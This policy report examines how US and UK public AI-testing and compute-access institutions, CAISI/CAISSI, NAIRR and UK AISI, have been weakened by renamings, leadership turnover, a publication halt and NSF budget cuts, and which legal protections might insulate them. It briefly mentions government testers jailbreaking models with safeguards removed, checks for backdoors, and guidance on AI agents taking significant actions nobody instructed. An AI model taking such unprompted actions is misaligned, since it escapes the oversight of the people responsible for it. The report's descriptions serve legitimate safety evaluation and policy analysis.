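# Protecting AI research access institutions from changes of government and budget cuts

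## What access brokers do and how governments can weaken them

An access broker is an institution that arranges for outside researchers or evaluators to use or test AI models, or to use the computing power needed to study them. Two prominent public brokers are in the United States. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Department of Commerce office that has had two other names, tests companies' models. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing power, data and models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does work much like CAISSI's. All three depend on budgets that a government can revise and on officials whom a new government can replace.

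Insulation means any legal or financial arrangement that makes it harder for a government to cut, redirect, take over or close an institution. AI brokers have had little of it so far. Some older institutions outside AI, such as broadcasters and medical research funders, have had more, and much of the evidence on whether insulation works comes from their histories.

### Why outside researchers need an intermediary

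Most developers of the strongest models, known as frontier models, keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on their own servers, and outsiders send queries through an interface. What outsiders can learn depends on how much further the developer opens the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the model's full internal activity and train it further.

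The level of access affects the findings. Someone who can test only the public product is subject to its safety filters and usage limits, and may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when a filter merely blocked it. Testers also have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, that a version without safeguards could assist a cyberattack, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Guarding against these risks takes staff time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, describes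 the resulting deadlock, in which developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators go without the information they need. There is no accepted standard for how much access is enough, and access still depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026).

That discretion also covers who gets access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for its restricted model Mythos Preview before the company widened access to more than 200 companies and governments. In the discussion under *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant observed that the early list consisted of organizations with critical infrastructure to defend. A research group with excellent security would still not have qualified.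 This was a reasonable way to choose if the aim was to patch software quickly, but it leaves open who chooses which groups get access for research.

Some evaluators work without a public intermediary. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, deals directly with developers and needs no public budget. But many assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can come to depend financially on the companies whose products they assess. A public broker avoids that dependence, but it relies on a government for its money and instructions.

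### What a broker supplies

A standing agreement with developers is the hardest thing for a single researcher to obtain. In May 2026 the US office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release, and that developers may give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the office's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms.

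Secure testing makes such agreements acceptable to the companies. The methods are mostly common in other industries: temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, non-disclosure agreements, and rooms where visitors read documents on site. A permanent institution can set these up once and use them for every model. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

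Computing power is a separate and, for most academics, more basic shortage. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run and train AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. Public programmes fill part of the gap. ACCESS, a computing programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions.

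That review is also a service, because when a public body selects projects, scientific merit can count for more than a company's commercial interest or its need for cyber defence. But public agencies run few access programmes. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing. Frontier developers ran six, universities or groups of them ran three, and a public agency ran one, the NAIRR Pilot (the trial version of NAIRR). Seven of the ten published no measure of whether anyone used what they had awarded. The paper also followed one award, a 25-seat workspace, into a US university, which had given no substantive reply 18 days after the request for approval. The case shows that a count of awards is a poor measure of a broker's output, though it cannot show how common such delays are.

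A public broker may also leave researchers dependent on commercial vendors. NAIRR mixes computing time with credits from such vendors, and *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) argues that the two support different kinds of science. Subsidized access to a company's model brings in more researchers but leaves the company in control of it. Openly downloadable models and regional computing centres give researchers more autonomy.

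The American testing arrangements are voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to the models most capable in cyber operations up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. It also invites developers to choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out a compulsory licence, creates no enforceable rights, and applies only as far as appropriations allow. A broker working under these arrangements cannot compel a company to provide access to a model, so much of what it offers is competent staff, secure premises and the confidence of developers, all of which a government can damage quickly.

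### Five ways to weaken a broker

A government can change a broker's mission without changing its staff or budget. In 2025 the US office received a narrower mandate centred on national security, which Hurel and colleagues note includes searching for hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems. NIST, the standards agency that houses the office, says in its release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the office's older agreements "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. Giving a broker's work to another agency has a similar effect. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the early-access scheme covers, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

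A government can weaken an access broker by cutting its budget. In the United States, that takes an act of Congress, which gives the broker's supporters a chance to resist. British ministers face a much lower barrier because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons.

The executive can withhold money that the legislature has already approved. It can do this alone and, if it delays payment long enough, without announcing anything.

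A government can replace the institution's leaders. A new director can shift the institution to other work without formally changing its mission, and developers may trust it less once the people they negotiated with have left.

A government can also close the broker. A minister can do this alone if a minister set the broker up, but abolishing a body created by statute normally requires another statute. Even then, the government may be able to dismiss the staff and leave the body existing only in law.

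These methods call for different defences. Guaranteed income will not keep a broker testing models if its new director wants to stop, and a director with a secure term can do little without money.

### One dollar through the US budget

The American budget offers many places to stop a payment, and the NSF, which leads NAIRR, shows most of them.

Federal funding starts with an authorization, a law that creates a programme or sets the sum it may receive but doesn't provide the money. The sum authorized can be much larger than the sum provided. Congress had authorized $17.8 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. The administration requested $3.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The year before, Congress had provided about $9.1 billion.

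The president submits the budget request after the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has reviewed, and often changed, what each agency asked for. This work begins about 18 months before the fiscal year. Congress does not have to follow the request, and in this case its committees did not. The Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion for the NSF, and the House committee proposed $7.0 billion.

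Federal money becomes available only when a law, called an appropriation, provides it. Congress normally votes on discretionary appropriations every year, so a broker that depends on them could be cut each time. If the fiscal year starts without an appropriation, Congress can pass a temporary one; otherwise the affected activities shut down. For fiscal 2026, the temporary law came on 12 November, six weeks late, and kept NSF funding at the previous year's level until 30 January.

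Mandatory funding doesn't depend on this vote because a standing law provides it. The NSF gets a little, partly from fees on visas for skilled workers. The administration sought to cut the agency's discretionary funding by 57%, but the same budget documents showed its mandatory funding rising from $229 million to $240 million.

After Congress appropriates money, an agency cannot spend it until OMB releases it in portions, often quarter by quarter. This step is called apportionment, and OMB can attach conditions to it. In 2019, for example, OMB used footnotes in apportionment documents to hold back security assistance for Ukraine (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *The Executive Budget Process*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that this broke the law. Withholding or delaying money that Congress has appropriated is called impoundment.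 A 1974 statute permits some delays but forbids those made merely because the president opposes a programme.

Congress can cancel money it has already appropriated by passing a law called a rescission. The president may propose one and withhold the funds for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers it.

The NSF lost $234 million for research facilities in a less common way. Congress had labelled the money emergency spending for fiscal 2025. In March 2025 the president declined to agree that there was an emergency, so the money became unavailable without another vote.

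At this stage, a small broker without its own line in the appropriations law can lose funds even if its agency's total stays the same. Congress usually appropriates lump sums that cover several programmes, and an agency may move money between programmes within one account unless a statute restricts it.

The next step is obligation, a legally binding commitment to spend, such as a signed grant or contract. This step matters most to recipients because the government now owes them the money. An agency can't use annual funds for new commitments after 30 September, so officials can block spending that Congress has approved by not signing anything before then. Payment, which budget law calls an outlay, follows as the bills arrive. The agency has five more fiscal years to pay what it properly committed, after which the Treasury closes the account and cancels any remaining balance. Until the grant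 is fully paid, the agency can still end it early if its terms allow.

Congress sets the amounts at the start of this process, but the executive controls most of the steps after the vote. A guarantee that binds only future Congresses does not constrain the executive during those steps.

### The protections

Each of the main forms of insulation answers one or two of these threats:

- Longer money is meant to carry a broker past a single bad budget year: a multi-year appropriation stays available to commit for more than one fiscal year, and an advance appropriation is money voted now that becomes available in a later one.
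- Mandatory funding is meant to remove the annual cut by removing the annual vote, although permanent spending laws last only "unless and until changed, which it often is", in the words of CBPP's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*.
- A federal trust fund, a Treasury account reserved by law for one purpose, is meant to stop a government from diverting the money elsewhere, but Congress can change its terms.
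- An endowment, invested capital that the institution owns and whose returns pay for its work, is meant to defeat both cuts and withholding, since no official has to release the income.
- A founding statute is meant to prevent a minister from changing the mission or closing the body by order, because the duties stand in law.
- A board with fixed, staggered terms is meant to slow the replacement of leaders, especially where its members have for-cause removal protection, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty; the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) counts the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision among the new constraints on that kind of independence.
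- A separate corporation, with its own staff, contracts and bank account, is meant to make takeover and closure harder than they would be for an office inside a department.

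## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The Department of Commerce created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has stayed inside NIST and kept testing companies' models throughout.

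Congress funded the office's work as part of NIST's appropriation but never passed a law establishing the office. The executive branch set its name, duties and place in the Commerce Department, so a later commerce secretary could change any of them by announcement.

### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. It also carried out the American and British governments' first joint evaluation, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gathered a consortium of more than 280 members.

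According to slides NIST (2026) presented in March 2026, government testers working under agreements of this kind get access to a model before and after its release, and share their results with the developer in confidence so that it can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service, which lets the testers "jailbreak" the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) without breaking the contract.

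The office has a second type of agreement, with research organizations such as METR, RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. These agreements give it private test sets and proprietary data, and allow it to share the test sets it has improved. As NIST describes them, neither type of agreement lets an academic query an unreleased model. Outside researchers benefit mainly from what the office publishes, so an order to stop publishing can deprive them of most of that benefit even if the testing continues.

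By March 2026 the office also chaired a task force on AI and national security, whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Several agencies were by then pooling their testing through the office.

### The statement of June 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. Other staff left too, although public accounts rarely give numbers. The institute did not take part in an AI summit in Paris early that year, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

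As that headline suggests, the administration first considered a name that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the announcement also left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged, including its work with other countries. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing the office's purpose in similar terms on 27 May. He said companies and customers would want to know whether someone had checked a model and whether it was safe, and added, "And we're not going to regulate it."

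The final name, which did not include "safety", came a week later, on 3 June. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The duties listed below that quotation were less of a change. The office would still make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, write guidelines and coordinate with other agencies. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the statement gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Foreign models received much more attention. The office would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, and track international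 competition.

Lutnick also told the office to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a duty that fits poorly with testing. It requires the office to argue for the companies whose models it examines. If the office reported that an American model was safe, a foreign regulator might reasonably wonder whether it was acting as a tester or an advocate.

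Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic" and said it moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. MacKenzie's reading fits the office's methods, since the testers kept their tools, agreements and parent agency, which Burkhardt (2025), NIST's acting director, confirmed a week later in *NIST Announcements*. But the government now wanted the testers to examine somewhat different things, so Stanciuc's reading fits the office's priorities.

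The administration also gave the office a lot of work, which suggests that it did not want the office to wither. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the office seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. One was to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The office published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

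### Two departures and an acting head

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the office, and dropped him within days. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and her other sources said Burns was still onboarding at the time. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* instead reports that the White House intervened and removed him on his fourth day in the job.

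The department gave no reason beyond the change of direction. Press accounts, including Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, attribute Burns's removal to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. If these accounts are right, another department's dispute with Anthropic decided who would run an office that tests models from Anthropic and its competitors.

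Chris Fall took the job instead. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July after three months.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). The department had not presented it as temporary in April, when its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director three weeks earlier, also became the agency's acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the post was still vacant in November.

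The turnover was among the office's leaders. In July Transformer reported that the office still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and now heads the office's AI safety work. Two unnamed sources told the publication that model testing was continuing as before. An evaluation team can keep testing models for some time without a permanent director, but it has more difficulty negotiating with a developer's chief executive or defending its findings in a meeting with cabinet members.

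In 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the Commerce Department formally made the decision. The office seems to have tested the model at issue days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The office also had little involvement when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

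### The halt in published evaluations

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the office's new testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported this on 9 June, a week after the executive order on advanced AI.

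That order helps explain the timing. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring advanced models' abilities in cyber operations. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The office had been leading unclassified evaluations of some of the same abilities, and its reports could reveal what the new process was meant to keep secret.

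Secrecy can improve security, because a detailed account of how a model finds and exploits software flaws could help an attacker choose a model. But it also deprives defenders and researchers of useful information, as the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) argued to two White House officials on 26 June. He wrote that the office's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings benefit later researchers. Budd supported the NSA's role and asked that the office be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

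The halt was partial. On 17 July the office released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The office judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Later that month the office and UK AISI published a joint evaluation of another downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and reported a similar finding about its safeguards.

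Both exceptions concerned Chinese models, which would fit a rule against publishing results about American ones, although no public document states such a rule. The reports on Chinese models had apparently become narrower too. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reporting that the office had stopped including results on propaganda and censorship. The key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with this, since they cover its capabilities and safeguards but not political content. The Action Plan had asked for work on that subject, but the words "as appropriate" left officials free not to publish it.

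Democrats sent two letters in August. In his, dated 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the pages about the agreements, and the block on reports, and to answer by 1 September. He said the White House had ousted both directors, but Commerce says Fall resigned. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026) reported that senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had written to the White House on 4 August. In the U.S. Senate letter (2026), they asked what public process and standards the administration uses when it limits access to a frontier model, and urged it to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework".

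Such letters put questions on the record but cannot compel an answer. Because the office had no statute, Congress had little else to rely on. Khanna could cite a policy document from the administration itself, but no law that required the office to publish anything.

Since the summer the office has mainly issued guidance. In October it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices include shutting down such activity, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

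Guidance of this kind is useful, but it replaces little of what outsiders lost. Universities and nonprofits can write guides to good testing practice themselves, but they usually cannot test an unreleased American model with the safeguards removed. The office's agreements with developers allowed such tests, so it could report results that were rarely available elsewhere.

### "Super Intelligence" and the White House

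The second renaming came from a change in the president's terminology. Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence", and he issued an executive order requiring the executive branch to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By 30 September the office was recruiting, or at least describing its teams, under the name CAISSI.

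The second renaming hardly changed the office's duties. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and keeps the instruction to oppose foreign regulation. The largest difference is that the office now works with "NIST staff", where the earlier text named a particular NIST laboratory.

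A more consequential change may have happened without any announcement. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials who knew of the conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. On 4 October Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

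The claim therefore rests on two unnamed people who no longer work in the government. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the office. In September, the office's careers page still listed it as formally reporting directly to NIST's director. An informal request would not change that line of authority, and would leave no order for a journalist to obtain or a congressional committee to examine.

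Critics cited by AP fear that the White House could politicize decisions on matters as serious as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts making policy. Others argue that an office close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps more money.

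The second view has some merit. During the dispute over Mythos and Fable, the office had good technical information but few people with power paid attention to it, and a direct line to the White House might have helped. But so far there is more evidence for the fears. By November, the administration had already dropped a director, apparently because of where he used to work, and had stopped the office from publishing. The office also didn't need the new arrangement to win the administration's support for a larger budget, because it had that support months earlier.

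### The budget

Congress allotted the office up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). This is a small part of NIST's budget for AI research and measurement, which ARI (2026) and 25 other organizations put at $55 million when they asked Congress for an increase in April 2026.

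AP put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. The budget ratios probably differ because Transformer counted a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million for 2026.

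The office's budget was small, but the administration tried to increase it. For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress to more than double the budget, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, which Gates and Szakal (2026) presented to NIST's advisers in June. (The base in those slides is slightly higher than the $10 million that other accounts give.) The same request would have cut NIST's overall budget by over a quarter, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added.

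The money was for the redirected mission. Gates and Szakal said its purposes included faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI, dominance over foreign competitors, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A larger budget would pay for more evaluations but would not give anyone outside the government a right to read them.

More funding for NIST's AI office had support from both parties. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the NIST office "can certainly benefit from more resources", particularly to recruit experts whom companies can pay much better. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to write the NIST office into law, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year. Even so, NIST's 30 September update to the office's careers page marked all six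 teams as not hiring.

The office's main trouble in 2025 and 2026 was that the government changed its priorities, replaced or lost its leaders, and controlled what it could publish, rather than that its budget was cut. Guaranteed income might have allowed it to hire, but would not have solved these problems.

### What became of access

The testing arrangements appear to have survived these changes. In September the office's careers page still described leading companies as voluntary partners that let it evaluate their most capable models before release. The companies had some reason to continue, since OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support.

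The testing's achievements are harder to judge. Transformer observed that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American office found. That comparison may be unfair to the American testers, because their agreements provide for sharing results in confidence and a developer could have fixed problems without crediting them. But without published assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether the office found few flaws or found more and reported them privately.

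The leadership turnover could still have made developers lose confidence in the office. Anthropic had more reason than most to withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, because its former employee had lost the director's job and the government had restricted the company's products.

### What a founding statute would have changed

According to Transformer, putting the office's duties into law would help protect it from political influence and keep a hostile administration from easily abolishing it. The second claim is stronger than the first because a statute gives good protection against abolition by announcement alone, but this administration never tried to abolish the office.

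A law naming the institute and listing its duties would have made the two renamings difficult. It would also have prevented Lutnick from dropping any listed duty in June 2025. It might not have stopped him from adding duties, since an agency head can usually assign extra work that the law does not forbid. He mostly added work and shifted the emphasis, so the office might have changed in much the same way under its original name.

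Careful drafting could have made the most difference to the halt in publication. Congress would have needed to require public reports, perhaps by a deadline, and to say what officials could withhold. A duty to test models would not have been enough, because the office went on testing them. Any such law would almost certainly exempt classified information, and the June 2026 order moved some of the most sensitive measurements into a classified process. But officials would still have had to justify withholding each report, and Khanna could have asked about a breach of the law rather than a departure from an Action Plan.

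Protecting the director would have taken separate provisions. Establishing an office in law does not give its head a fixed term, so Commerce could have dropped Burns just as quickly if the statute did not cover appointments. Rules on qualifications might have made an unsuitable replacement less likely, but Fall was qualified and still left after three months. Congress could also have allowed dismissal only for cause, but the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision has made that protection less dependable.

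A statute would have done the least to prevent the informal reporting that AP's sources described. Congress could require the office to report to NIST's director, but formally it already does. Staff may still take the White House's requests seriously if they expect it to influence their budget or the choice of their next director.

A founding statute could have directed the office to seek agreements with AI developers and made it a steadier partner, which might have encouraged companies to sign. It would not have obliged them to hand over a model unless Congress had also imposed that duty on the companies.

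## The National AI Research Resource and the cuts at NSF

NAIRR has fared better under the Trump administration than NSF, the agency that runs it. The White House asked Congress two years in a row to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused the first time, but NSF still cancelled grants, lost staff and made far fewer new awards. In September 2026, NSF set up an operations centre meant to turn NAIRR from a trial into a lasting programme.

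### How NAIRR works

NAIRR mostly hands out resources that belong to others. It began as a pilot in January 2024, when NSF, 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners pooled computing time, datasets, AI models, licensed software and expertise. The private partners supply services instead of cash. They include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that NVIDIA promised technology worth $30 million over two years.

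A researcher starts at the pilot's web portal, which lists what the partners offer. Some resources, such as open datasets and downloadable models, are free for anyone to use. For scarcer ones, such as supercomputer time, the researcher submits a request, and the project receives an allocation if the request passes review. Support staff then help the team get started.

NAIRR had connected more than 400 teams in 48 states to these resources after 18 months, and about 900 teams in all 50 states after two and a half years. Its official goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust", so safety researchers are among its intended users. But they compete for computing with researchers in many other fields. NSF's examples of the pilot's achievements include work in agriculture, drug discovery and cybersecurity.

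An allocation supplies machines and tools, but a research team also needs salaries. Many American academics are paid from ordinary federal grants, so a cut to NSF's grants can leave a team with computing time but no staff to use it.

### The Operations Center and its $35 million

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. NSF invited bids for a successor organization in September 2025, two months after the White House's AI Action Plan had called for a "lean and sustainable" way of operating NAIRR. A year later, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California San Diego, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin.

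The new NAIRR Operations Center will coordinate the organizations that supply resources, build a new portal, train users and gradually take over work that several separately funded teams do for the pilot. It must also set up a forum in which users elect their own chair and board. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the document that invited the bids, bars the centre from spending its award on research projects, on the main computers that researchers use, or on competitions to decide which resources NAIRR should fund. Others pay for most of the resources the centre coordinates.

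The new operations centre is to receive up to $35 million over five years, an average of up to $7 million a year. NSF's invitation to bid offers one award of "up to $35,000,000 for a period of up to 5 years", and the San Diego centre's own announcement, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), also gives $35 million over five years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* mistakenly reported that NSF planned to spend $35 million annually for up to five years, which would total $175 million.

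An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's normal appropriations cover the centre. NAIRR has no founding statute, although members of Congress have introduced bills to give it one. The centre has no separate source of federal income, so it depends directly on NSF's budget.

### What Congress voted

The table gives NSF's discretionary funding in billions of dollars. The figures for fiscal 2025 and the proposals for 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the rest come from the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Fiscal 2025 serves only as a baseline, because Congress carried over the 2024 level that year.

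| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | – | 9.06 |
| 2026 | 3.90 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 8.75 |
| 2027 | 3.96 | 7.00 | 8.83 (draft) | Undecided in early December 2026 |

In January 2026 Congress rejected the proposed 57% cut and passed an NSF budget about 3% below the 2025 figure. The actual reduction was smaller, because the president had cancelled $234 million of NSF's 2025 funding, leaving the agency about $8.83 billion to use that year.

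The White House then asked for almost the same cut again, requesting 55% less for 2027 than Congress had just provided. The House committee backed a cut of 20%, and the Senate committee's draft, published on 12 November, would give NSF about 1% more than in 2026.

None of this is final. The Senate text is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup", the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. NSF is funded by a continuing resolution, a temporary appropriation that expires on 11 December. If Congress extends it into the new year, a Democratic-controlled Senate will take over the negotiations.

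In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, argues that NSF lost its standing with the executive branch while the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it." That is hard to reconcile with the House committee's 20% cut, but both chambers did reject cuts as large as the president wanted. NSF would look like a fairly safe host for a broker if the total Congress appropriates were the only concern.

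### How researchers lost money anyway

In April 2025, NSF began ending large numbers of grants it had already signed, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, judged many of them too concerned with diversity, equity and inclusion. Harvey (2026), in *Trump eliminates NSF advisory board*, put the year's total at more than 1,500 grants frozen or cancelled, worth over $1 billion. A New York Times count from May 2025, summarized in The Daily Climate's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*, put the total at more than 1,600 cancelled grants worth about $1.5 billion. Some of the affected grants dealt with AI, including the detection of deepfakes.

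New awards slowed at the same time, and by late May 2025 funding for new research grants was 51% below its ten-year average. The agency caught up before the fiscal year closed on 30 September, committing about $8.17 billion, roughly as much as in 2024. But the number of new research grants fell 20%, from 11,000 to about 8,800, according to Briefly's summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*.

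The slowdown was worse in fiscal 2026. Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks federal grants, found that NSF made no awards from 4 to 12 June, and called the pause unprecedented in the modern era of federal science funding. Zhang (2026) reported in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that, with less than a month of the fiscal year left, the agency had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years.

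This time the explanation was partly how NSF divided its research budget among its directorates, each of which is responsible for a group of fields. Congress gave the research account $7,176.5 million in 2026, the same amount as in 2024. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared how the agency divided the money in the two years. Funding for the technology directorate, which supports applied work and small businesses, rose by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. Social science lost 40%, biology 27% and engineering 17%.

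Congress had tried to prevent this. In its final agreement for 2026, it said that no directorate's funding should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six ended up below that floor, including the computing directorate, which houses NAIRR. The technology directorate's gain accounts for only about a third of the losses, and Widder traces most of the remainder to cross-disciplinary programmes, administrative support and polar research.

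Many programme managers learned of the changes late. One unit in mathematics and physical sciences learned from an 18 June memo that its budget for the year was 30% below the 2025 level of about $260 million, according to *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. An internal memo also warned staff, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs", the principal investigators who lead funded projects. Unnamed sources suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion programme for independent research teams (Eos). NSF had not explained the cuts when Widder wrote in December, so the link to X-Labs is unconfirmed. Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) is consistent with it, reporting that the agency was withholding $1 billion for a special White House project.

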